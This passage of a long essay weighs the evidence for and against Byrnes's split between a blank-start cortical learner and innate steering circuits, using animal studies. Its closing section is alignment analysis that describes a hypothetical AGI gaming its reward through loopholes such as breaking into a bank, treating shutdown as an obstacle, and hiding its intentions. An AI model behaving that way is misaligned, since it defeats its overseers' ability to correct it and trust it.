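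Byrnes already allows that the olfactory bulb may be an exception. If it works like the thalamus rather than the cortex, the only change is that the learner that handles smell begins one stage further from the nose.

The pallidum is the hardest of the three to classify. Cisek traces it to the same embryonic region as the striatum, which would suggest it belongs in the learning part. Its many cell types resemble those of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Chen and Macosko put all of it in the steering part. Byrnes has left some of it undecided since July 2024. These answers differ because they rest on origin, cell types and procedure. Whichever answer neuroscientists adopt, a learner that starts blank would still receive signals from fixed rules.

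A correction to a large structure could change the algorithmic claim as well as the anatomical map. If the cerebellum, with its 50 billion granule cells, turned out to be useful before any learning, more than half the neurons in the brain would be exceptions. It would then be hard to maintain that brains get nearly all their skills from a learner that starts blank.

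## Does innate structure in the cortex refute the split?

The cortex is more likely than the cerebellum to contain exceptions. It is the largest structure in the learning part, and researchers have found organised circuits in it before an animal has seen anything. If those circuits are useful content, the learner does not start blank, and Byrnes is wrong about the algorithm as well as the anatomical division. How much this matters depends on what the genes can do with the circuits.

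### A head start or a pointer

Some inborn structure speeds up learning without supplying any of the learned content. One example is the convolutional network, which came up in the comments on *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Suppose a network has to detect a pattern of 5 by 5 pixels anywhere in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The pattern can appear in 784 positions. A network with no assumptions about space needs a separate unit for each position, and each unit needs a weight for each of the 1,024 pixels, which makes 802,816 weights in all. A convolutional network applies the same detector at every position, so it has only 25 weights to learn. Those weights still start out random, and the design doesn't determine whether the detector will learn to respond to vertical edges or to whiskers.

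Byrnes used this kind of network to argue that learning from scratch can be practical. The reader who doubted this replied that it showed why learners need a head start. Both can be right, because the network has a head start and still begins with random weights.

A pointer would be a different matter. Suppose every human cortex contained a cluster of cells that responded to spiders, whatever the person learned. Evolution could connect that cluster to the circuits for fear, and people would fear spiders before they had met one. The steering part may well have a detector for small scuttling shapes, but that is only a cue for spiders. What an adult means by "spider" also covers the word, a cartoon and a spider that sits still. It is hard to think of any cue that would pick out a friend.

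So for each finding we can ask whether genes, which contain no information about an individual's life, could use the cells it describes to attach a feeling to a particular concept. If not, the finding is evidence only that the cortex has a head start in learning.

### Cells that prefer edges before any vision

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to edges at a particular angle. This orientation selectivity is the best-documented inborn structure in the cortex. Kittens open their eyes after about a week and ferrets after about a month, and in both species many cells are already selective by then. Light can reach the retina through closed lids, so blurry early vision might have caused this selectivity. To test this, researchers raised ferrets in the dark from before the age at which light through the lids has any effect.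 According to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development of direction selectivity in visual cortex?*, the cells were still selective for orientation.

The selective cells also form orderly maps, in which neighbours tend to prefer similar angles. *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* cites studies that found such maps in ferrets before their eyes opened, and normal maps in kittens whose eyes had been covered for their first three weeks. The maps deteriorated when the eyes were covered for longer. Experience seems to maintain these maps rather than create them.

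Experience does create some other properties, and these vary between species. Ferrets need to see before their cells come to prefer one direction of movement, but mice do not. Mice raised in the dark for over a month did, however, lack normal adults' sensitivity to the structure of natural scenes. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* compared how cells responded to their preferred part of a film when its surroundings were natural or scrambled. In the dark-reared mice, natural surroundings reduced firing by 61% and scrambled ones by 52%, a difference that could easily be chance.

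The evidence from ferrets and kittens shows that connections in the cortex are not all random when the eyes open. But this early structure does not give genes a way to specify which cells represent a particular object. A cell that responds most strongly to vertical edges will respond to a tree, a door frame and a person standing up, so connecting it to a fear circuit would be useless.

The visual cortex, however, is also laid out by position in the field of view, and in monkeys this layout exists at birth, so genes could target cells that respond to the upper part of the view. Evolution might combine this location with a few simple features to build something like the mouse's detector for diving birds. The finding that the mouse hardly uses its visual cortex to escape is therefore better evidence for Byrnes's account of that reaction than his argument from a blank cortex is.

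### Waves in a retina that cannot yet see

When the reader cited the experiments on animals without visual experience, Byrnes asked whether the result held even without retinal waves. Rodent retinas start to respond to light only in the second week of life. Before then, waves of spontaneous activity spread across the retina and travel through the thalamus to the visual cortex. Neighbouring cells fire together as the front of a wave passes over them, so a learner that received the waves could find out that neighbouring points go together and that the world contains moving edges. Byrnes suggests that the waves are fake sensory data that the cortex learns from before it has any real data.

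The reader replied that blocking the waves damages the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mutant mice whose waves are less well coordinated have cells that respond abnormally, and they fail to follow moving stripes with their eyes. This fits Byrnes's suggestion, because we would expect it if the cortex learned from the waves.

*The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that Hagihara and colleagues blocked spontaneous activity in developing mice and found no loss of orientation selectivity. But *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* cites evidence that the adult map does not form properly if both spontaneous activity and vision are missing. Both results could be right if single cells can become selective without any activity but the map needs activity to form properly. The same paper reports that some cells in the retina prefer particular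 orientations, and that this preference develops largely without retinal waves or vision. The cortex may therefore receive part of its tuning from the retina, which is outside the learning part.

Byrnes's appeal to learning before birth is legitimate, but it could explain away almost any inborn skill unless experiments test each case. A skill counts as learned from the waves only if different waves would have produced a different skill. By this standard, the orderly map may be learned, but the selectivity of single cells in Hagihara's mice probably is not. Neither gives the genes a way to pick out the cells that come to represent spiders, because a wave resembles a moving edge but not a spider.

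### What newborn animals prefer to look at

Byrnes asks three questions about any report that a newborn does something useful. The first is whether the newborn really does it. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. The second is whether the baby has learned the behavior, since even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. The third is which part of the brain is responsible for it.

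A preference for faces passes the first test. Human babies look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth than at the same blobs upside down, and *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) cites reports of this preference only minutes after birth. Learning is harder to rule out in babies than in chicks, because most studies tested babies who were at least a few hours old, whereas experimenters can control everything a chick sees from hatching onwards. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer face-like patterns too.

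The strongest evidence that this ability reaches the counterpart of the cortex comes from Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024), in *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*. To keep chicks from seeing faces, they housed them for a week in cages of non-reflective material, and the experimenter wore a black mask. They recorded from 540 neurons in a part of the pallium that combines information from several senses, while the chicks watched patterns of dots inside the outline of a head. The patterns included a normal face, an upside-down face, three dots in a line and single features. Of these neurons, 43 responded differently to the normal face than to every other pattern, and most of the 43 changed their firing at least twice as much for the face as for the average of the others.

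Chance alone would have made about 20 neurons look selective for any given pattern, so the excess is about 23. Another 39 neurons preferred a beak alone, and 33 each preferred the upside-down face and the line, which is slightly more than chance would produce. Only the cells that preferred the normal face passed stricter statistical tests than chance results would pass. The finding is credible but modest, and it does not show that the chick has a dedicated face area.

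If these cells detect faces without having learned to, they are an exception to Byrnes's claim about the cortex. But they may only be passing on a signal from below the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that the chick's neurons carried information about the face very soon after it appeared, which suggests that an earlier stage had already recognised it. Older lesion studies also suggest this. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011), damage to several regions of the chick's forebrain disrupted visual learning, but none of the lesions tried by then had removed the chick's tendency to turn towards its own kind.

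A detector below the cortex would not necessarily support Byrnes's location claim, because his learning part includes some regions below the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara consider the amygdala a promising candidate for the detector's location, and Byrnes mostly treats it as belonging to the learning part. His claim stands if the detector is in the superior colliculus, but if it is in the amygdala, the steering part extends into a region where he did not expect it.

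Scalp recordings from babies one to four days old show a response to face-like patterns that seems to come partly from the cortex, although this method locates activity only roughly. Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the face areas that other monkeys have. One explanation is that the monkey's cortex begins with a map of the visual field, and the region that handles the centre of the view becomes the face area because faces usually appear there.

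If that is right, the face area develops in a predictable place even though it starts with no knowledge of faces. Evolution could then connect that region to something else, and the connection would work in every monkey that grew up among faces. So the genome can contain a pointer to a learned concept, as long as nearly everybody learns the concept and the wiring puts it in the same region. Byrnes's inference that a blank start rules out such pointers holds only for concepts without a predictable location. "Friend" is probably such a concept, because no single kind of input defines it.

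Newer studies have examined chicks' preferences for more complex things than dots. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (2024), Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues showed newly hatched chicks points of light that moved like pairs of hens. Female chicks preferred hens that faced each other to hens standing back to back, and males had no preference. A difference between the sexes in animals that have never seen a hen is good evidence of an inborn preference, though it does not show where in the brain the preference arises. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics* (2026), Zanon, Lemaire and other colleagues examined preferences for statistical patterns in images. Such patterns are properties of scenes in general, so a preference for them would give learning a head start rather than direct the chick to a particular thing.

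### Chicks that go on believing in hidden objects

*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether chicks expect a hidden object to stay where it is. Byrnes describes the experiments in a blog post, *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*. The chicks hatched in darkness and then lived in rooms whose walls displayed a single moving object, which they came to follow as they would a mother. For four days, they never saw one thing pass behind another. Then the object disappeared behind one of two screens. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object for at least the first half minute.

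In a second experiment, the chicks saw the object go behind a screen thousands of times before the test. For four of them it was always where it had disappeared, and for the other four it always turned up behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. In the test, all eight again went to the screen where they had last seen it, and the two groups did not differ.

A head start normally loses its influence as evidence accumulates. If the chicks had corrected an inborn expectation by only 1% of the error at each contrary event, less than a ten-thousandth of it would have remained after a thousand such events. The result therefore suggests that the expectation came from something that learns extremely slowly or not at all. But each group had only four chicks, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of experience.

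Wood and colleagues mainly propose a strong bias in the chick's learning algorithm, though they also mention training by retinal waves. Byrnes thinks it more likely that a fixed circuit in the superior colliculus keeps a map of where something worth approaching might be, and updates it as things move. Such a circuit would work only in a world where objects do not teleport, and it could never learn that it was in a different one. He calls this a hunch, and could not confirm that the superior colliculus can shift its map as the eyes move.

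The thousands of ineffective lessons favour his explanation, but the experiment measured only where the chicks stood, so it does not show where the circuit is. Either way, the expectation applies to any object, so the genes cannot use it to pick out a particular kind of thing.

### Can a newborn's cortex control anything?

Byrnes's third question, which part of the brain is responsible, has the most direct evidence. Morton and Johnson concluded in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. They proposed that an inborn mechanism called CONSPEC first draws a baby's attention to faces, and that a second, initially unspecialised mechanism then learns about them. One reason was that babies' preference for a static face pattern fades in the first months, and by five months they are more interested in detailed, moving faces. This is close to Byrnes's picture,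 where CONSPEC would belong to the steering part.

Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the newborn cortex cannot produce movements. In rats, the motor cortex connects to the spinal cord within days of birth but doesn't control movement until at least three weeks later. Until then, its neurons fire after a movement rather than before it, so it behaves like a sensory area. In kittens younger than 60 days, electrically stimulating the motor cortex caused movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% once they were nearly three months old. Yet stimulating the superior colliculus of a two-day-old kitten moves its eyes, limbs, neck, whiskers and ears.

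Nobody can do such experiments on human babies. Blumberg and Adolph estimate that cortical control of movement begins at three to six months, partly because 271 developmental events happen in nearly the same order in 18 species of mammal. They also note that a stroke in the cortex around birth doesn't paralyse a baby as it would an adult, and that the disability usually appears only after six months or more. However, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex does cause movements in newborn humans, even premature ones. They reply that a working connection doesn't prove that the cortex uses it. That is fair, but the absence of cortical control in human newborns is therefore an inference.

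Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, object that scans of babies under six months show cortical networks organised much as in adults, including responses to faces and language. They think it more plausible that the cortex weakly influences a baby's gaze from the start and that this influence gradually strengthens. They admit that their proposal, like the one they criticise, goes well beyond the data. Blumberg and Adolph reply in *Infant action and cognition* that the dispute is about not only which part of the brain moves a baby's eyes but also whether adults inherit ideas such as number and morality from infancy.

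Byrnes needs only the claim that the steering part produces whatever useful things a newborn does without having learned them, which is weaker than the conclusion Blumberg and Adolph defend. Blumberg and Adolph's evidence supports this weaker claim well for rats and cats, but it is no evidence that the cortex is blank. A cortex could contain a finished face detector that looked useless until its connections to the muscles matured, and then worked without any practice. Byrnes's definition refers to outputs that help the organism, so a pre-wired but disconnected cortex would satisfy it at birth. The definition is therefore too broad, and his description of random starting weights expresses what he means better.

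In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, Byrnes mentions rats that had their entire cortex surgically removed. They got around reasonably well and could swim to a platform they could see, but they sometimes got stuck in narrow passages and failed to find a platform hidden under the water. The reader who raised the orientation maps also objected that animals can already find their way around when their eyes first open. The rats weaken this objection, because animals may not need a cortex for that.

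### Would evolution leave the cortex blank?

The reader also asked why evolution would not prepare the cortex if it could, since oriented edges have existed for as long as eyes have. Byrnes answered by pointing to the random wiring of the granule cells, but the evidence from ferrets supports the reader on the early visual cortex, which evolution prepared by some means.

Zador generalised the point in his 2019 critique, arguing that animals are born with highly structured connections that let them learn quickly. In his view, the genome is too small to list these connections, so the genes must encode them in compressed form. Most of this is compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis, which allows for compact rules that give learning a head start. Zador also treats the brain as a whole, so his argument doesn't establish which part produces innate behaviour.

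Describing evolution as pretraining is a stronger claim, because it implies that the newborn cortex should already do useful things. The edge detectors fit this claim, but two other findings do not. Ferrets must see movement before their cells can prefer a direction, and monkeys must see faces to develop face-selective areas. At most, evolution seems to have pretrained the first stages of perception and left the later ones to experience.

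Evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby make the strongest claim for innate structure, since a specialised module for judging mates or detecting cheats would come with its concepts built in. Byrnes thinks their subject is worthwhile but their framework is mistaken. They would need evidence that such a module exists before the relevant learning. Finding it in all adults is not enough, because similar learners with similar rewards will acquire similar skills. In Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. A simple inborn detector picks out cases where one thing makes another move, and the system learns to classify the likely mover as a hand. It can then infer where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. Everyone who learned this way would recognise hands and gazes, so both abilities could easily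 be mistaken for inborn modules.

Rich activity in a cortex without experience need not mean that evolution put content there. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki compares the brain's early patterns of activity to a dictionary of nonsense words that gradually gain meaning through experience. In his comments, Byrnes likened this to the finding that a large random artificial network contains, by chance, some smaller networks that are nearly right for a given task, and that training picks them out.

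### When does a growing brain start?

All these arguments assume that there is a moment when the cortex is in its starting state. The reader who asked when a brain is "initialized" doubted this, and concluded that whether something belongs to the initial state or to later refinement is a matter of taste. The difficulty is real in the ferret, whose visual learning has at least three possible starting points: when waves first reach its cortex, when light first reaches it through closed eyelids, and when its eyes open.

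We don't need a single starting moment if we define the starting state separately for each concept, as the state of the brain just before it receives its first information about that concept. For edges, this is before the retinal waves begin. For faces, it is before the first face is seen, and for "friend" it is presumably after infancy. The cortex can therefore be prepared for edges while it is still blank for friends. An experimenter can also test the claim one concept at a time by withholding the relevant experience, as the studies of ferrets, chicks and monkeys did.

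Under this definition, the claim that the whole cortex starts with random connections is false for edges, unless learning from retinal waves accounts for all the early tuning, which Hagihara's result makes unlikely. The narrower claim, that the cortex contains no pointers to particular concepts before it has learned them, fits the evidence much better. Byrnes held this narrower claim from the beginning, so he did not adopt it to avoid refutation. It has to allow for concepts such as "face", which may have a predictable location in the cortex once an animal has learned them.

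The chick's face cells are the main challenge to the narrower claim. To serve as a pointer, they would have to be identifiable by their position or type and keep responding to faces as the chick learned. The recordings came from animals about a week old, and the face-selective cells were mixed with many others that preferred something else or had no preference. Following the same cells while a chick gets to know real hens would show whether they keep responding to faces, and switching off the pathway from lower brain regions would show whether they detect faces themselves.

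## Do learning and feedback in the steering part refute the split?

If the chick's face cells detect faces without having learned to, the learning part contains something inborn. Conversely, the steering part learns, since experience changes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part also sends them many signals. A critic could conclude that both parts learn and both steer, so there is no real difference between them.

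### Mice that win fights

Male mice attack intruders without training, but a mouse that has won several fights attacks more readily. Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, looked for the cause in the hypothalamus. On five consecutive days they put a smaller male into the home cage of each of 138 mice. Most residents became more aggressive. Their aggression levelled off by the fourth day and remained higher for up to three months, the longest period tested. About 23% did not become aggressive at all.

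Cells in the hypothalamus that trigger attacks receive signals from part of the amygdala, and this connection was stronger in the mice that had responded to the training. To find out whether the stronger connection caused the aggression, the researchers made the cells on both sides of it sensitive to light. Light pulses that strengthened the connection made mice that had never fought attack sooner and for longer. Using light to weaken the connection after each fight largely cancelled the effect of the training. The mice that had not responded had less testosterone than the others. All of these less aggressive mice became aggressive when the researchers gave them more testosterone, though the dose raised their levels to over twice those of the naturally aggressive mice.

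The strengthening resembled the kind that stores memories in the hippocampus, but Byrnes describes it as a tally of fights, and the experiments with light support him. The light acted on the whole connection at once, whichever fibres carried which signals, yet it had much the same effect as real fights. So the overall strength of the connection seems to matter, not the pattern of strong and weak synapses within it, and the circuit can store just one number even when thousands of synapses change. The hippocampus is different, because strengthening all its synapses equally would not give an animal the memory of a particular place.

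This learning may adjust a few numbers rather than one. *Potentiation of divergent medial amygdala pathways* (2020) reports that attacking strengthens two pathways from the amygdala, one of which controls how long attacks last and the other how often they happen. Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* adds that this experience probably changes several places in the brain. But even a dozen numbers would be few compared with the connections that a cortex adjusts.

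### Salt appetite and the alignment of sight and sound

Byrnes's second example is a rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt and then develops a lasting appetite for it. He credits a circuit in the hypothalamus, but the study he cites did not identify a circuit linking gene activity there to appetite. In *Water deprivation-partial rehydration induces sensitization of sodium appetite*, Pereira-Derderian, Vendramini and colleagues (2016) deprived rats of water, not salt, and then let them partly rehydrate. After repeated rounds, the rats drank more salt solution. The activity of three genes in the hypothalamus also rose, by 43%, 60% and 159%. These genes belong to two hormone systems that the researchers suspected of a role in salt appetite. Rats of a strain with inherited high blood pressure hardly changed their intake.

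His third example is the superior colliculus, which has one map of where things appear, one of where sounds come from and one for moving the eyes. When the maps line up, an animal that sees a flash or hears a noise looks straight at its source. If the animal wears prism glasses, which displace everything it sees, the maps can correct themselves. Byrnes says he doesn't know the details, but he guesses that when the animal looks towards a movement and finds it off centre, its brain shifts the map a little. The system might then need only eight adjustable numbers, because lining up two maps takes four (a shift and a stretch in each of two directions) and lining up three means doing this twice.

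Prisms that displaced only the left half of the view would test this guess. If the map can shift only as a whole, the animal could not correct the left half without making the right half wrong. If each patch of the map can shift separately, a map with 1,000 patches has at least 2,000 adjustable variables, a horizontal and a vertical shift for each patch, rather than a few.

### Variables inside fixed rules

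Byrnes's general reply is that a system can change without being a learner. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he points out that a video game tracks a player's health and possessions, but nobody would say the game is learning to play. He calls such quantities in the brain "idiosyncratic mutable variables". A circuit like the fight tally has only a handful of them, while a learner may have millions, and only the learner would work better if it were bigger.

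Chen and Macosko similarly say that triggers such as puberty, body fat and social rank change the strengths of an animal's competing drives, and they compare this to updating variables in the code that a company writes for its own rules. If someone enters a new income in a tax program, the bill changes but the tax rules do not. Their example of caribou shows how limited such variables can be. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Now that the climate has warmed, the animals arrive at the wrong time but still migrate by day length. The rule that times their migration evidently lacks a variable that would correct it.

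Counting the adjustable numbers and scaling up do not settle some cases in the grey area that Byrnes concedes. The rule that raises the value of a light after juice adjusts only one number, so by counting it is a tally, but that value starts at 0 and everything it reflects about the light has to be learned. A map that corrected itself patch by patch would have thousands of numbers, but it would presumably be useful from the start and could only ever learn alignment.

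In these borderline cases, a more informative test is whether the genes determine what each number stands for. The tally in the mouse always stands for fights won, and a patch of the map always stands for a direction. In a network that starts with random weights, nobody can say in advance what any weight will stand for. If the genes fix what each number in a circuit stands for, the circuit can have many adjustable numbers without being a learner in Byrnes's sense.

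### Harder cases in the hypothalamus

Some newer findings are harder to describe as a tally. Remedios and colleagues (2017), in *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, used a miniature microscope to watch cells in the region of the hypothalamus that controls fighting and mating. In males without social experience, other males and females activated overlapping groups of cells. The groups separated as the mice gained experience, until each sex had its own group. They did not separate in mice that could investigate others but not mount or attack them. Experience therefore changed which cells responded, not only how strongly they responded.

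Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to separate the groups, and it led to attacks a day later. Such a short experience seems unlikely to have taught the cells a complicated distinction from nothing. It may have activated one that the genes had already prepared. Researchers could test this by checking whether unusual experience can produce a different grouping, such as a male whose cells group some females with males. If experience can only produce the usual two groups, it triggers the distinction more than it teaches it.

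A learned action can also come to excite these cells. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes mice that learned to poke their noses into a device for a chance to attack another mouse. Early in training, the cells hardly responded while the mice poked. Once the mice had learned the connection, the cells became active before, during and after each poke. Mice could not have inherited a response to the device, so some part of the brain must have learned about it, but the recordings don't show which part. The hypothalamic cells may have learned, or the learning part may have sent them a prediction of the coming fight. Blocking signals from the learning part should abolish the response only in the second case.

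Learning from defeat is the hardest case for Byrnes. Osakada, Yan and colleagues studied mice that lose a single fight and then avoid the winner for weeks (*A dedicated hypothalamic oxytocin circuit controls aversive social learning*, 2024). According to World Wide's *Private oxytocin supply and its receptors in the hypothalamus*, the pain of defeat activates cells that release the hormone oxytocin. The oxytocin helps strengthen the connections of other hypothalamic cells, which then respond more to cues from the aggressor. Destroying the oxytocin-releasing cells impairs this learning.

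If the mouse avoids that particular winner, it must have stored something about an individual, and only its own experience could determine which one. Suppose the hypothalamic cells receive 500 cues, such as smells, and a defeat strengthens the connections for whichever cues are present. The circuit would have 500 adjustable connection strengths, with no initial preference among the cues. A version with more cues would distinguish more mice, so the circuit would pass Byrnes's test for a learner. Alternatively, the amygdala or cortex may have already recognised the winner, with the hypothalamus receiving only the result.

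A learning system in the hypothalamus would be an exception to the location claim. It would not contradict the algorithmic claim, because the pain of defeat would still determine what the mouse learned to avoid, and genes rather than experience make pain bad.

The visual escape reaction also changes with experience. Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, found that mice need certain areas of the visual cortex to learn not to flee from an apparent threat overhead, but no longer need them once they have learned. The lasting change is in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus. As the mice learn, the nucleus's inhibitory inputs weaken, so its cells respond more strongly to the threat and suppress the escape reaction. The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* places this nucleus in the thalamus, which Byrnes does not assign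 wholly to either part. The finding contradicts the view that the cortex stores everything it learns. It is less clear that the nucleus is a learner in its own right, since it may store only how strongly to react to a dark shape.

### What the steering part hears from the learning part

The other objection is that the two parts exchange so many signals that neither directs the other. The dopamine recordings from the 1990s show that learned information reaches cells in the midbrain. These cells fire at a light after training, and since a light has no inborn connection with juice, they must be receiving something the animal has learned.

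The hypothalamus receives such information too. The attack cells in Stagkourakis's experiment get part of their input from the amygdala, most of which Byrnes places in the learning part. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* reports that mice become more aggressive after watching a familiar mouse fight, and that this requires a part of the amygdala connected to the hypothalamus. Mice have to learn which other mice are familiar. It is not yet known whether watching a fight also strengthens the connection to the hypothalamus, as fighting does.

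Another example is a group of hypothalamic cells that release hypocretin, a substance that promotes wakefulness. In *Decentering Cognition*, Bechtel and Huang report that these cells' inputs include the amygdala, older parts of the cortex, and the lateral septum, which Byrnes counts as part of the striatum. The cells also respond to hormones that signal hunger and fullness, and to signals about the time of day. They send hypocretin to many regions, including one that contains dopamine cells. So the cortex, striatum and amygdala have at least one route to the dopamine system through the hypothalamus.

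Bechtel and Huang use these cells to argue against "cortico-centrism", the view that cognition takes place mainly in the neocortex, while the rest of the brain supplies its inputs and carries out its commands. They describe the nervous system as a heterarchy, a network with no top level, in which many kinds of processor each send results to many others. Jellyfish show that a nervous system can work with little centralization. A net of nerve cells coordinates their swimming, a ring of pacemaker cells sets the rhythm, and signals from elsewhere stop it when the animal is eating or detects a threat. In vertebrates, the basal ganglia normally inhibit other regions and select an action by releasing the regions that produce it. They can do this even in animals without a cortex.

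Byrnes could accept nearly all of this. His steering part runs many behaviours without the cortex, and he compares the two parts to connected gears in one machine rather than a ruler and its subjects. The many processors in a heterarchy can still fall into two kinds, those that start blank and those that genes lay out in detail. Bechtel and Huang count the basal ganglia as a different kind of mechanism from the cortex, whereas Byrnes puts the striatum and cortex in the same part. But they classify by structure, and he classifies by whether a region learns from scratch, so both could be right.

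Chen and Macosko's emphasis on chemical signals is more of a problem for the idea that the two parts have a narrow interface. Many hypothalamic cells release substances that spread far beyond a single synapse. Chen and Macosko count dozens of such signalling systems, many of which start in the steering part and reach receptors all over the brain. They also note that GLP-1 drugs, which seem to help against addiction, act on hundreds of cell groups in the steering part and on the striatum and hippocampus. But a substance can reach a billion cells and still carry little information, because at any moment it conveys roughly one number, its concentration. Dozens of such numbers are little information compared with what cells in the cortex send each other, although the same concentration can have different effects in different places.

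### How fixed circuits can use learned predictions

Byrnes explains why signals run in both directions by assigning the two parts different functions. Learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, send the steering part predictions of what is about to happen, and fixed circuits assign a value to what is predicted.

Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage, and a moment later a tube squirts very salty water into the rat's mouth. A predictor in the striatum receives signals from the cortex, including some that respond to the lever, and its prediction starts at 0. After each squirt, the taste circuits of the brainstem send it a signal of 1, meaning "salt". If the predictor corrects half its error each time, its prediction reaches 0.875 after three squirts.

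The genes cannot refer to levers, but they can determine that the predictor's output always goes to the same circuits in the steering part. Training by the salt signal ensures that this output always means "salt is coming". One fixed circuit can use it to release saliva in advance. Another can apply a simple inborn rule that multiplies the prediction by −1 if the body has enough salt and by +1 if it has too little.

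Now suppose the rat becomes short of salt for the first time in its life. The table compares this arrangement with a simpler learner that stores only one number for the lever, how good or bad it has turned out to be. The simpler learner counts each squirt as −1 before the shortage and +1 during it.

| Moment | Value in the simpler learner | Prediction of salt | Worth under the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
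| After three squirts, with enough salt | −0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| Lever appears when the rat is first short of salt | −0.875 | 0.875 | +0.875 |
| After one squirt in this state | +0.0625 | 0.9375 | +0.9375 |

In an experiment that Byrnes discusses, rats first learned to avoid a lever that signaled water as salty as the Dead Sea. When drugs made them short of salt for the first time, they approached the lever eagerly, before they had tasted the water again. They could not have learned from experience that salt is good during a shortage, so the result is strong evidence for an inborn rule that acts on a learned prediction. A simpler learner with no such rule would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted the salt again. The result doesn't show that the prediction comes from the striatum or that the rule is in the hypothalamus.

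The arrangement works only if the fixed circuits sometimes override the learner's estimates. One of the predictors in Byrnes's account estimates how good a thought is overall, and the steering part often accepts this estimate. If it always did, an estimate of 0.8 would come back as a confirmed value of 0.8, the error would be 0, and the learner would never correct itself. Byrnes therefore supposes that the steering part overrides the estimate when it has its own information, for example about pain, taste or hunger.

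### Learning that would rewrite the standard

The algorithmic claim would be false if experience could freely change what counts as rewarding. Testing this requires distinguishing a reward from something that merely predicts one. A tone that has come before juice acquires a value, but if the juice stops, the correction rule soon brings that value back close to 0. If the tone had become a reward in its own right, it would keep its value and could train the animal to do new things without any more juice. To refute the claim, researchers would have to show this for stimuli that evolution could not have prepared the animal for, and show that the reward circuits themselves had changed.

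Finding that the reward function has many possible settings would not be enough to refute the split. Ten tallies with ten settings each allow ten billion reward functions, but all of them concern the same ten things, such as fights and salt. Experience could make a mouse care more about winning fights, but no setting would make it care about something the tallies don't track, such as prime numbers.

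Songbirds are a more serious challenge, because the song that a young bird memorises becomes part of its standard, and storing a whole song takes far more than a few numbers. Something similar may happen when a chick comes to follow the first moving object it sees as if it were its mother. In both cases, however, the goal of copying a song or following a mother is innate, and the animal learns only which song to copy or which object to follow.

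This makes "a few variables in fixed rules" too narrow a description of how the standard can change. It is more accurate to say that genes determine what kinds of thing can become rewarding, while experience may supply much of the detail. None of the findings in mice, rats or birds contradicts this. The defeated mouse would come closest to contradicting it if it kept avoiding the winner through many later meetings in which the winner did not hurt it, because its fear would then no longer depend on the pain that caused it.

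## Which objections matter for designing AGI?

Engineers building an AGI on the brain's principles would need to know how a learner comes to want one thing rather than another, but not whether a mouse remembers its defeats in the hypothalamus or the amygdala. Their machine's motives would depend on how its wants arise. An objection to Byrnes's split matters to them if it changes the explanation of how wants arise, or if they plan to copy something from the brain.

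### The argument from brains to AGI

Byrnes's argument starts with the claim that the machine would learn its concepts without anybody labelling them. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he imagines it learning things as varied as the colour of tyres, with seventeen exceptions, and a hunch about which inequality to try on a certain kind of maths problem. Its concept of a human being would be somewhere among these unlabelled concepts, if it had formed one at all.

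The next premise is that all the machine's motives would come from a reward function that its designers would write. Byrnes pictures a "reward function slot" in the source code.

The code in the slot could refer to a number in a bank's database, but it could not simply refer to a learned concept such as "human being". Byrnes concludes that nobody yet knows how to give a brain-like AGI the motives its designers intend. He calls this the technical alignment problem and leaves open which motives the designers should choose.

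Byrnes also concludes that an AGI's default motives would be unlike human ones, which requires two further premises. One is that general intelligence doesn't require human social instincts, the inborn drives behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes points to highly capable sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and ethics correctly but don't care about either. Their example shows that intelligence is possible with very different social drives, but not that it is possible with none. Byrnes thinks sociopaths do have some, since they would rather manipulate people than toys.

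The other premise is a prediction that developers will reward whatever is easy to measure. Suppose they give a program one point for every dollar added to a company's account. A day of honest sales might earn it 1,000 points, while a million-dollar loan would earn it a million points without making the company any richer. The developers can subtract debts from the score, but a program that plans well will look for another loophole, such as breaking into the bank's computers. Byrnes argues that there is no principled difference between a loophole and a clever solution that the developers would have welcomed, so a program that finds one will find the other.

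Developers currently deal with this by switching the system off, changing the reward and training it again. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* Byrnes predicts that this approach will stop working once a system plans well enough, because it will treat being switched off as an obstacle and may hide its intentions. He limits the prediction to systems that care about the state of the world weeks or months ahead. People care about that too, but they also have other kinds of preference, and he thinks a brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture. This part of the argument is about planning, so no discovery about the cortex or the hypothalamus could refute it.

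### What designers can choose

AGI designers can choose an architecture that differs from the brain's. They could start an artificial cortex from random weights even if the human cortex turned out to be pre-wired, or pre-wire it even if the human cortex turned out to be blank.

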